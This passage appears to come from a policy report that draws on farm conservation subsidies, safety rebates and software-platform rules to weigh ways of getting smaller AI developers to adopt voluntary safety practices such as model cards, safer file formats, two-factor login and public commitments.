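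Payments make the most difference when a practice costs the farmer more than it returns, which isn't true of every expensive practice. Grid sampling requires a considerable investment, but farmers expect it to raise their yields, and an estimated 40% of those paid for it in Ohio would have used it to some extent without the payment.

High additionality doesn't necessarily make a practice the best use of public money either. In an example from the 2014 report, conservation tillage costs the government $25 an acre and saves five tons of soil a year. If half of the adoption is additional, each extra ton costs $10. A structure that costs $70 an acre, saves ten tons and is 80% additional works out at $8.75 a ton, slightly cheaper. At $120 an acre, the same structure would cost $15 per extra ton, and the government would do better to pay for tillage. (The report gives $12, which leaves out the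 adjustment for additionality.)

Payments can also produce documents more reliably than they change what farmers do. Claassen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 88% of paid farms with written nutrient plans would not have had one without the payment. Paid corn growers applied 1.2% of their nitrogen in the autumn, when rain can wash it away before the next crop needs it, compared with an estimated 12.9% without the payment. They also seemed to use 21 pounds less nitrogen per acre overall, but the data covered only 26 paid corn farms, so that difference could easily have been due to chance.

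### How far to trust the estimates

Matching can only account for characteristics that a survey records. If keen farmers are more likely both to apply for payments and to adopt practices, and the survey doesn't measure keenness, the estimates will still overstate the effect of the payments. In a 2011 version of the Ohio study, Mezzatesta and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden trait would have to be to undermine their results. A trait that raised the odds of enrolling by a factor of 1.3 would be enough for conservation tillage, compared with a factor of about 12 for filter strips. The high estimate for filter strips is therefore much more reliable than the low one for tillage, though a hidden trait of this kind would mean that the true figure for tillage is even lower.

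Larson (2024), in *Additionality and Duration in Cover Cropping Incentives*, avoided much of this problem by comparing farmers who had all applied for money. Officials score applications to the Environmental Quality Incentives Program and fund them from the highest score down until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cutoff probably differ little from those just below it, and none of them can predict where the cutoff will fall. Larson estimated that 95% of the cover cropping under contract would not have happened without the payments. This is probably an upper limit, because farmers without contracts often failed to report their cover crops, while Larson counted every field under an active contract as having one. An earlier matching study, which Larson cites, put the figure for Iowa at 54%.

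Most of these methods also miss any effect on farmers who never receive a payment. South Dakota State University's *Cost share programs create a spillover effect for widespread cover crop adoption* (2025) reports that most of the recent adopters in its study had received no cost-share. The researchers argue that earlier payments created the first adopters and that others then copied them. That is plausible, but unpaid farmers may have had other reasons to start. Yu (2025) provides firmer evidence that payments can raise adoption across a whole area. Using satellite images, Yu found that extra federal funding in parts of the Mississippi basin raised cover-crop adoption by 29%, which would be an increase from 10% of fields to about 13%, for example. Yu also linked greater adoption upstream to less nitrogen in the water.

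### What happens when the payments end

A farmer who is paid to adopt a practice for three years may drop it in the fourth. Jackson-Smith, Halling and colleagues (2010) checked this in *Measuring conservation program best management practice implementation and maintenance*. They studied a Utah watershed where 90 landowners had signed conservation contracts, most of them in the 1990s, and interviewed 55 of the landowners in 2006 and 2007 with the original files and aerial photographs on hand.

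Landowners had not carried out 16% of the 541 contracted practices assessed. In nearly all of these cases, the landowner didn't recognise the practice as part of the contract. Landowners had since dropped 21% of the practices they did carry out, which left about two-thirds of the 541 in use.

| Type of practice | Carried out | Still in use at the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Structures, such as fences and manure stores | 96% | 83% |
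| Planting, clearing and levelling | 90% | 83% |
| Management, such as grazing and fertiliser plans | 73% | 49% |

A fence stays up unless someone removes it, but a farmer has to decide every season whether to follow a grazing plan. The researchers counted even modest changes in management as adoption, so the 49% figure may be too high. About a third of the dropped practices belonged to people who had cut back their farming, given it up or sold land for building. In another 22% of cases, the farmer had understood the practice to be temporary. Landowners kept up 71% of the practices eligible for cost-share and 54% of the others, but the eligible practices included all the structures, so the payments may not explain the difference.

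Cover crops are even easier to drop than a grazing plan. Ferraro, Bowman and colleagues (*Beyond adoption*, 2025) used records from Indiana, where state employees drive a fixed route and note what is growing in the fields on either side. They followed the fields that had cover crops in 2014 and asked 110 local conservation experts to predict what had happened to those fields.

| Cover crops from 2014 to 2019 | Experts' median prediction | Actual share of fields |
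|---|---|---|
| In at least three of the six years | 71% | 41% |
| In all six years | 50% | 4% |

Nearly a third of the fields had no cover crop in any of the following five years. The records include both paid and unpaid fields, so they don't show how many farmers stopped because a payment ended. National figures are similar. In *Persistence of Cover Crop Use in Crop Production in the United States*, the USDA Economic Research Service found that, in two of three sources with yearly data, at most 54% of fields with a cover crop had one again the next year.

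Timing explains some of this. Farmers have to plant cover crops around harvest, and Wisconsin Watch (2025) reports that when the two jobs compete, they prioritize the cash crop. Many farmers also drop cover crops or use them only in some years. The Iowa Nutrient Research Center attributes slow growth in Iowa to this pattern, with the share of farmers using cover crops rising from 17.7% to 22.9% over one study period.

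This turnover matters for the Environmental Quality Incentives Program, which pays only for new practices on the assumption that farmers who have adopted a practice will continue it. If most adopters lapse, paying a former adopter to start again could produce as much additional adoption as recruiting a new one, and Ferraro and colleagues suggest it might be cheaper. They calculate that if the pattern held, fewer than 30% of Indiana's fields would have cover crops in any one year, even if every field had them at some point.

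Larson's economic model helps explain which farmers drop a practice when payments end by separating the cost of starting it from the cost of keeping it up. A farmer with a low starting cost and a yearly profit will adopt the practice without help, so paying that farmer achieves nothing. If the practice is profitable but expensive to learn, three years of payments may lead to decades of use. If it loses money every year, the farmer will use it only while the payments last.

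Programmes that seek the highest additionality may therefore enrol many farmers who will soon stop cover cropping. When Larson compared regions and sizes of operation, the groups with the highest additionality during their contracts showed the smallest lasting effects. Overall, the results suggest that payments substantially increased cover cropping even after the contracts ended, but the estimates are imprecise.

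### The tractor rollover bar

Many farmers on small American farms went without tractor rollover bars, even though a bar needs little effort once fitted and protects the person who usually pays for it. These advantages should make farmers much keener to buy a rollover bar than to plant a filter strip.

Tractor overturns are a well-known danger on farms. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research agency, counted about 1,400 deaths from them between 1992 and 2005. A roll bar used with a seat belt prevents almost all such deaths. American manufacturers have fitted roll bars to nearly all new farm tractors since the mid-1980s, but tractors last for decades, and about half of those in use in the mid-2000s still had none. Federal safety rules did little to change this on small farms, because they don't cover family members and inspectors generally can't enforce them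 on farms with ten or fewer employees.

Fitting a bar to an old tractor cost roughly $1,000. The owner also had to find out whether anyone still made one for that model, order it and get it installed. Someone who has driven the same tractor for 30 years without an accident can easily put that off.

New York began to tackle both problems in 2006. The state paid 70% of the cost up to a fixed limit, and a free telephone line helped farmers find the right bar, compare prices and claim the rebate. Farmers have since fitted more than a thousand bars through the programme. Some would have bought one anyway, but most probably wouldn't have, since so many had gone without for decades. The programme's record can't be used to separate the effect of the money from that of the help line, because farmers got both.

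*The Social Marketing of Safety Behaviors* (Sorensen et al., 2011) reports a trial of rebates and safety messages in four regions of New York and Pennsylvania. Researchers surveyed 391 farm managers before and after the campaign. One region got rebates, another got safety messages and promotion, a third got all of these, and a fourth got nothing. Farmers' readiness and intention to fit a rollover bar on their tractors rose most in the region that got both rebates and messages. This suggests that a rebate works better when farmers also hear a reason to use it. But each approach was tried in only one region, so local differences could have affected the results, and farmers don't always do what they intend.

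Sweden instead made roll bars compulsory on new tractors from 1959 and later extended the rule to older ones in stages. Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee (1998) report in *Sweden's Thirty-Year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* that deaths from overturning fell from more than ten a year per 100,000 tractors in the late 1950s to fewer than one by 1990. Other improvements in tractors and farming may have contributed, but few could account for so large a fall in this one kind of death. The rule also applied to owners who would never have called a help line.

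### When people mean to act but put it off

Price could explain the low uptake of rollover bars, but so could procrastination. An experiment with maize farmers in western Kenya, reported in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011), separates the two explanations. The farmers could profit from fertiliser and often said they planned to use it, but many never bought any. They had money after the harvest but had often spent it by the time they needed the fertiliser months later.

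In the experiment, a field worker visited some farmers just after the harvest and made them a short-lived offer of fertiliser at the full market price with free delivery. Free delivery saved the farmer a trip to town, which is worth little compared with the price of the fertiliser. Yet the offer raised the share of farmers using fertiliser by roughly half, at least as much as a 50% discount offered later in the season. If price had been the main obstacle, the discount should have worked better, because it was worth much more than free delivery.

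For example, suppose going to the shop today feels as bad to a farmer as paying $10, but going next week feels only as bad as paying $7, because people give less weight to future effort. The farmer keeps putting the trip off. Free delivery worth $4 that ends today lowers today's figure to $6, which is less than $7, so the farmer buys. Without the deadline, next week's figure would also fall, to about $4, and the farmer would still wait.

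The effect faded once the offers stopped, as one would expect if the farmers had overcome a delay without changing their habits. The method also works only when people already want the product, so a deadline will not persuade a farmer to plant a filter strip that loses money every year.

### What subsidies might do for AI developers

If small AI developers respond as farmers do, a subsidy for the practices they already favour would mostly waste money. The developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues already put the most effort into data quality and security, so paying for these would be like paying for conservation tillage. A fund would probably produce more work that developers wouldn't otherwise do if it paid for incident reporting, or for tests of whether users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Both take up the developer's time and mainly protect other people.

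If the fund gives grants for writing safety policies, it could produce many policies and little testing, much as the number of nutrient plans grew without a clear fall in fertiliser use. Developers would find it harder to qualify with paperwork alone if the fund paid them after they handed over test logs.

Monitoring and repeated testing are the practices most likely to lapse because, like a grazing plan, they require continuing work. Removing dangerous material from training data is more like building a terrace, because it requires no further work once the model is trained. But it protects only that model, and the developer must decide whether to do it again for the next one. A one-time grant makes sense if the main obstacle is learning how to run a test. If each test costs more than it brings in, the fund would have to keep paying or find a cheaper test.

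A well-timed offer could help developers who already intend to test. A fund could offer a free session with a tester, which the developer must book before training ends, while there is still time to fix a problem. The same offer in launch week would resemble the late discount in Kenya, because the developer may already have promised customers a release date.

Small grants may also not be worth the paperwork. In earlier research that Larson cites, applicants to the Environmental Quality Incentives Program reported spending 8.4 hours on planning and applications and 1.9 hours on forms after acceptance. That is modest for a contract worth tens of thousands of dollars, but 29% of the non-applicants surveyed said the application was too complicated and slow, and 31% said the same about proving that they had done the work.

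For a startup that values staff time at $100 an hour, the same application process would cost $840, plus another $190 if the application succeeded. The farm programme accepted about 46% of applications in 2012 and 2013. At that rate, a testing grant would have to be worth about $2,000 to justify applying. For smaller grants, a fund would do better to give every developer the test without an application, or to pay someone to advise developers who call on which test fits their model and help them run it.

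## Trials and cases of outside influence on smaller AI developers

Researchers have tested advice on thousands of farmers, but they have run very few experiments on AI developers, all of them small and limited to documentation or lists of possible harms. The nearest substitute comes from software security, where the operators of code-sharing websites have spent years trying to get programmers to adopt security practices. Many of those programmers, like many smaller AI developers, work alone or in small teams.

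### A trial of model cards

In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote model cards for 42 models on the site. All were among the site's 5,000 most downloaded models, and each previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after it got its new card, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

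| Week the cards went up | Models | Change in downloads with a new card | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| November 14 | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

The cards apparently made no difference in one week and a large difference in the next. Chance explains this at least as well as the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden the effect in the earlier batch. Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models too. In a batch of 16, one model whose downloads happened to triple would raise the average by 12.5 percentage points, which is about as large as the average rise of about 12% across all 42 models.

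The trial measured how users responded to a card, not whether developers can be persuaded to write one. It still matters for adoption because it suggests that writing a card might be worth the developer's time, since many small labs would willingly spend 40 minutes to get 12% more downloads.

Developers might not write about risks, though. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined which features of model cards are associated with popularity on Hugging Face. The most important ones help a reader understand the model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. The study did not separately measure sections on limits, risks or misuse, although 12 of the 18 popular cards that the researchers read closely included such material. A developer who wants downloads therefore has a reason to write clear instructions, but no evidence that describing the model's failures frankly will attract users.

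### Prompts and stories

Software can remind developers what to write while they work. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 16 people who had shared machine-learning models spent about an hour improving a poor model card and the model it described. Half, chosen at random, had a panel beside their code that listed the sections of a model card, explained each one and linked to good examples. It also warned them about empty sections before they exported the card. Three of the eight with the panel added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the other eight did.

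This result is fragile. If three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics anyway, a random split would put all three in the panel group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three didn't see the panel until the end of the last task, so the panel can hardly explain what that person wrote. The panel didn't make the cards more accurate either. The original card contradicted the code in three places, and most people in both groups fixed only one of them.

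People who think a subject is irrelevant can also easily ignore reminders about it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that already had templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. Its data scientists largely ignored the templates. One data scientist said she would use them only if she had to, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

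Nahar and colleagues then tried to get such people interested. They recruited 29 practitioners, most with no special commitment to responsible AI, and asked them to list harms that their own projects could cause. Everyone did this first without help and then with stories that a language model had written about their project. A randomly chosen group got bland stories, while the rest got stories with a specific victim and a severe, surprising outcome. In one of the latter, software that schedules lift repairs neglects a lift because its only user is a disabled employee.

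| Stories in the second task | Minutes on the first task | Minutes on the second task | New categories of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Vivid | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

The difference is large for such a small experiment, and both sets of stories were about the same length, so extra reading alone doesn't explain it. But participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and listing harms is much easier than preventing them. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to ask 25 of the participants what they had changed, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described specific steps, such as checking data for safety before training on it, while the other three mostly described vague intentions. Nobody checked these accounts, and people who had made a change were probably more likely to reply.

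These stories may have held people's attention because they were about the developer's own product, unlike a general warning about harm. But attention may not change practice, just as knowledge did not change it among the Rwandan coffee growers. A story might be most useful just before someone offers practical help.

### A free conversion to a safer file format

Hugging Face has offered practical help on a much larger scale. Many developers save their models in a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers, so someone who opens a tampered file may run an attacker's code. In 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and loads faster. Like planting a filter strip, switching to safetensors mostly protects other people, in this case those who download the model.

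The company also built a free tool that converts a model and sends the owner a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can use it on any public model. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, traced these requests across 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of them and left 83.5% open. Acceptance rose from 12.7% of the requests made in 2023 to 30.6% of those made in 2024.

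The help seems to have mattered a lot for those who switched. Casey and colleagues also followed about 1,000 older repositories that were still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from accepting the tool's request. But 98.7% of the repositories that converted kept their old files, so users could still download the risky version.

Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. In the few requests that were discussed at length, people worried mainly about whether the converted model still worked, and some reported that it crashed or performed worse. In February 2024, security researchers showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service itself. One developer who favoured the format said it mattered more for faster loading than for safety. The owners who never replied may have had other reasons, or may not have seen the request.

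Later figures on the format seem to conflict. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors despite the platform's encouragement. But *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The two figures probably describe different groups, since the 6.6% figure appears to include old and little-used models.

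If so, publishers of popular new models have mostly stopped using pickle, while few owners of older models have converted them. Rollover bars likewise spread more on new tractors than on old ones. Old models can stay in use for years. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025. That figure overstates the danger, because according to *PickleBall* (2025), repositories that offered both pickle and safe files accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month, and many of those users may have taken the safe file.

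A default setting takes even less work from a developer than a pull request does. Of the 32,111 model cards that Liang and colleagues studied, only 639 had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of those the text matched the template of an automated model-building tool. Those developers got the section without deciding to write it. For a similar safety default, the tool would have to run a test, since a template alone can't show how a model behaves.

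### Security notices and compulsory logins

Some outsiders warn developers about a specific flaw and give them a ready-made fix. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for a flaw that lets a stranger read private files on a web server. They found 1,756 projects with the flaw and confirmed each case by attacking a copy of the project. They then used GPT-4 to write fixes and began reporting the flaws privately to the projects' maintainers, who fixed 14% of the reported flaws.

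That is a low rate for such a precise warning, although some of the projects may have been unmaintained. There was also no comparison group, so a few of the fixes might have happened without the notice. Owners accepted almost the same share of safetensors requests, 13.9%. The two practices are too different for the match to mean much, but in both cases someone else had done most of the work and the large majority of developers still did nothing with it.

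Platforms have had far more success with rules. Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It protects everyone who uses a developer's code, because someone who stole the developer's password could otherwise add malicious code to the next version. While it was mostly optional, 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of users of npm, a site for JavaScript code, had turned it on, according to figures from GitHub's security chief in The Record, a news site.

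GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) in March 2023, starting with the contributors whose accounts mattered most. Nearly 95% of those it told to enrol that year did so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). The two GitHub percentages cover different people, and important contributors may have been more willing to enrol from the start, but a gap of that size is hard to explain without the rule.

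GitHub also gave users a lot of help in following the rule. It redesigned the enrolment process and asked people to check their settings 28 days later, which helped a quarter of users repair a mistake or replace a lost device. Requests for support with two-factor login fell by a third, even though many more people were using it. GitHub reported these figures about its own policy, but it could see exactly who had enrolled.

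PyPI, the main site for sharing Python code, had a similar experience. In 2022 it announced that it would require two-factor login for the people who ran the most downloaded 1% of projects. Google's open-source security team paid for 4,000 free security keys for them, according to PyPI (2024). Some developers applauded, while others decided to distribute their code elsewhere (PyPI, 2023). The site later extended the rule to everyone. PyPI (2024) reports that by August 2024, about 80% of users who had logged in that year had two-factor login, and the site restricted what the rest could do until they enrolled. It also reports that over 140,000 users had enrolled, out of about 850,000 accounts, which is only around 16%. The percentage is presumably so much lower because many accounts are dormant. A model-sharing site would similarly understate adoption among active developers if it counted every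 upload ever made.

Trusted publishing, an optional practice on PyPI, has also spread, though less far. It lets a project release new versions automatically without storing a long-lived password, which saves work and improves security. More than 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came through it, according to PyPI (2025).

No law required two-factor login on these sites, so it still counts as a voluntary safety practice, even if it didn't feel voluntary to developers who were locked out. The method works best for practices that a computer can check, such as whether a login has a second factor or a model file is in a safe format. A platform that required a section on risks could check that the developer had written something, but a single sentence would pass. One company's model card, quoted in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, addressed ethical risks only by saying that the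 model used no demographic data.

### Customers, investors and courts

Other outsiders influence developers through money or the threat of losing it. Demands from banks and ties to large technology firms seem to have made some developers more careful. But a developer may produce the documents a customer asks for without changing how it works, as happened with the team in the study by Nahar and colleagues that filled in its templates late. Deng and colleagues describe the same weakness in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where organisations often make fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provide support or assign anyone with the skills to do it. Investors often have even less insight into a developer's work, as the founders in Winecoff and Watkins's study found.

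Courts could give smaller developers another reason to adopt voluntary safety practices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, developers in Texas can use the fact that they follow this framework or a similar one as a legal defence. Fryc also argues that courts elsewhere may use such standards to decide whether a company took reasonable care. This argument is plausible, but the precedents come mostly from older disputes over products such as cars and tyres.

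A legal defence is worth little to a company that expects to pay for little of the harm anyway. In the earlier example, the 12-employee company's own expected loss from an incident was $18,000 without the test and $9,000 with it. If testing also gave the company a complete defence against the remaining loss, it would avoid the full $18,000. Its total gain from testing would then rise from $54,000 to $63,000, which is still less than the test's $100,000 cost.

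Liability could discourage some testing. Fryc cites cases in which a manufacturer followed industry standards but still faced punitive damages, because it knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. A small lab might conclude that it is safer not to test for dangers. Ignorance is arguably a poor defence too, but a lab that has never consulted a lawyer may not know that.

The table compares these influences by whether they reach small developers, whether they offer help and whether they can see the result.

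| Source of influence | Reaches small developers? | Helps or demands? | Can it see whether the practice happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, if they publish models there | Mostly helps | Sees file formats and model cards, but not private tests |
| GitHub and PyPI | Yes, if they publish code there | Both | Yes, for logins |
| Researchers who report flaws | Yes, if the code is public | Help | Yes, by checking the code again |
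| Supplier of a closed model | Yes, if they build on it | Can do both | Can see use of the model, but not the startup's own tests |
| Corporate customers | Only those that sell to them | Mostly demand | Usually see only documents |
| Investors | Only those that seek funding | Mostly demand | Often can't judge the results |
| Courts | Yes in principle, but usually after harm | Demand | Only if someone sues |

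Public bodies mostly provide written guidance. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which developers in Australia became aware of fairness and transparency through the government's AI ethics principles. Anyone can read a document like this, but it doesn't let developers ask about a particular model or let the government check whether they did anything.

### What an AI extension agent would add

Hugging Face is the closest equivalent to a farm extension agent. It reaches a very large number of small developers, offers the conversion tool for free and has sometimes done the work for them. One employee wrote 42 model cards in about 28 hours.

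Writing new cards for the most downloaded models on Hugging Face would take only about 17 people working full time for a year. A small minority of repositories, roughly 45,000 models, account for nearly all downloads, and at 40 minutes each, their cards would take 30,000 hours. The actual work would be less, since many popular models already have good cards and large companies own some of the others. However, the 40 minutes covered only the writing, and testing the models would take much longer.

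Hugging Face also reaches most developers too late, because it sees a model only when the owner uploads it after training. A farm adviser, by contrast, can visit before planting, when the farmer can still change the plan. A startup that builds on a closed model may never upload anything to Hugging Face.

The farm trials suggest that an extension agent for AI, besides helping a small company choose and run its tests, would need to come back at the next release to see whether the company was still running them. GitHub's 28-day check is a simple version of this, and it caught mistakes that a count of enrolments would have missed. The agent would also need some reward for getting developers to carry out a practice, because the teachers in Malawi achieved little without one. Platforms could give the agent the names of developers whose models are becoming popular, so the agent would not have to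 contact thousands of people whose models nobody uses.

### Advice from people with something to sell

One objection to relying on intermediaries is that most of them have interests of their own. Hugging Face invented the format it promotes, and it benefits when models on its site attract more downloads. A company that sells filters will recommend them. A customer worried about lawsuits may ask for whatever paperwork would look best in court, even if it does nothing for the public.

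Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. The person who wrote the cards in the model-card trial was a Hugging Face employee and one of the paper's authors. That is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the trial, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and Liang and colleagues reported the disappointing batch alongside the good one.

Biased advice can be useful when the developer can check it. An owner who doubts the safetensors tool can load both files and compare the answers, as several did. Shopkeepers who sell seed and fertiliser also want to make a sale, but a farmer who takes their advice can see how the crop turns out.

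Safety testing is harder to check than file formats or logins, and the seller of a weak test has little reason to question a clean result. A seller also gains nothing by telling a lab that it can skip a test or use a free one. The case for a publicly paid adviser is therefore strongest for testing. Platforms already have their own reasons to encourage roughly the right practices for file formats and logins.

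## What smaller AI developers publish, sign and carry out

Surveys depend on developers describing their own work accurately. Public records offer a check, since anyone can count the model cards on Hugging Face, see which companies signed a pledge and look for the documents those companies promised to publish. But these records don't show anything a developer does but doesn't publish.

### How many models have a card

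In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and 42.8% of them had a model card. Liang and colleagues searched these cards by keyword for the sections a full card normally contains.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limits | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

These percentages leave out models with no card. Only about 7% of all models had a section on limits (42.8% × 17.4%), and some of those sections dealt with matters such as the longest text the model could process rather than dangers. Evaluation sections typically gave scores for how well the model did its task, not results of tests for harm. Over time, developers filled in the limits and evaluation sections less often and the training sections more often.

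Many more models now have a card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the site and found cards for 67% of them. Half the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

The rise from 43% to 67% probably overstates how much more effort developers are making, because software writes part or all of many cards. About 30% of models derived from another model have cards that include the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues measured the length of cards rather than their sections, so their figures can't show whether more developers now write about limits.

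*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the content of only 100 cards from the site. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% named uses the model is not meant for, and about 20% covered interpretability (why a model gives the answers it does). The two studies probably counted different things, because the figure for evaluation metrics is far above the 15.4% from 2022. A card can mention a metric without having a section on evaluation, and a sample chosen to span many types of model may also include few of the site's near-empty cards. Still, both studies found that developers write more about how a model works than about how it might fail.

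Findings differ on whether popular models have better cards. The 2022 figures suggest that they do, but *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* found no significant difference between the most popular models and less popular ones in its sample from Hugging Face. Both findings could be right if only the best-known models have better cards. In the data from Liang and colleagues, 39% of cards for the top 100 models had a limits section, but only 22.1% for the top 1,000 did, not far above the 17.4% for all cards.

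### What fine-tuners keep from the original card

Laufer and colleagues grouped models into families, in which a base model is the parent and the models that developers derive from it are its children. Nearly all the children had a model card, but on average it was about half as long as the parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. Fine-tuners therefore seem to shorten the documentation, often using a template, more than they copy or drop it.

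Dropping is probably more common than these figures show. Developers usually name the parent model in the card's header, so a derived model with no card may never appear in a family.

A short model card can be adequate. Someone who compresses a model to run on a laptop changes little about its behaviour and could reasonably link to the original card. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer who fine-tunes a model and copies the original card in full is publishing test results from before the change, and a simple count would still record the new model as well documented.

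Some fine-tuners also drop the conditions attached to a model. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, and anyone who passes on a derived model must pass on the licence too. When developers replaced this licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Across all licences, about 15% of some 320,000 derived models had a different licence from their parent, and most of the changes were towards more permissive terms. Developers who wanted to drop the restrictions apparently had little trouble doing so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

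The study also found that two children of the same parent model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. The comparison mainly used the labels on each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Fine-tuners may choose the same labels because they copy each other, which would be a peer effect, or because they have similar customers or use the same software. The automatic wording is evidence for the software explanation, because it appears in the cards of fine-tuned models but not in those of compressed or merged ones, which developers make with different tools.

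The model family trees alone can't distinguish a peer effect from a shared template. Conley and Udry faced a similar difficulty with pineapple growers, and AI researchers could borrow their approach by following developers who publish regularly. A peer effect would be more plausible if these developers started to write about their models' limits after another fine-tuner of the same base model did so and gained many users.

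### Counting models, developers or downloads

The share of models with a model card can differ greatly from the share of downloads that go to those models. Suppose a website hosts ten models, which people download 1,000 times a month in total. If only one model has a card and it receives 900 of those downloads, 10% of the models have a card but 90% of downloads go to a model with one.

| Models | Downloads of each | How many have a card |
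|---|---|---|
| 1 very popular model | 900 | 1 |
| 1 fairly popular model | 60 | 1 |
| 8 little-used models | 5 | 2 |

Four of the ten models have a card, so the plain rate is 40%. Those four receive 970 of the 1,000 downloads, so the download-weighted rate is 97%. If the other six developers each wrote a card, the plain rate would rise by 60 percentage points and the weighted rate by three. Deleting the most popular model's card would lower the plain rate by 10 points and the weighted rate by 90.

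The real gap in 2022 was almost as wide. Models with cards made up 42.8% of the total but received 90.5% of downloads, so the average model with a card had about 13 times as many downloads as the average model without one. The cards can't explain much of that gap, since even the better batch in the 42-model trial gained only 29%. More likely, developers with popular models have more reason to write a card.

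The rate is even lower if we count developers instead of models. The 32,111 cards came from 6,392 accounts, or 31% of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded a model.

The weighted rate is the better measure of how often users can read about a model before downloading it. The count by account better reflects what smaller developers choose to do, because one company can upload hundreds of models with the same template. That count is also flawed, since many accounts may belong to students who uploaded one experiment and never came back. But a reader who saw only the 90.5% figure might conclude that nearly everyone had adopted model cards, when more than two-thirds of the accounts had never published one.

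### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments on 30 yes-or-no criteria, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the criteria. The first seven to sign averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

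Company size does not fully explain this gap. The September group included IBM, Nvidia, Adobe and Salesforce, all much bigger than the startups that signed alongside them. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce each met between 50% and 53% of the criteria, while the younger companies Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI met between 37% and 43%. Size may explain some of that difference, but Apple, the last to sign, met only 13%, less than any startup. Inflection, a startup in the first group, met 37%, the same as Stability AI.

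The top six companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced models. Wang and colleagues think the commitments suited the first signers' businesses better. The first signers and those who signed two months later all had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so the gap matters little.

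Some commitments didn't suit the companies that signed them. All eight September signers scored zero on protecting model weights, as did Apple, Inflection and Meta. Several of the 16 companies largely don't develop models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they may have had few weights to protect. The mismatch also raised some scores. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

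A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Some secrecy about security makes sense, but publishing nothing is harder to justify, because at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the criteria on weights.

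The commitments were also vague. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, often because the commitments' wording was unclear. Conservation contracts in Utah were easier for researchers to check because each contract named specific practices.

The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies do. A company that already tested its models could sign and carry on as before, just as a farmer can take a payment for conservation tillage he would have used anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done for each commitment. They say these reports should help to show what the companies would not have done otherwise.

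### The Seoul commitments and the European code

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would assess and manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked nine companies against this promise, using evidence up to June 2026. The five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all signed and published a framework. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had signed but had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

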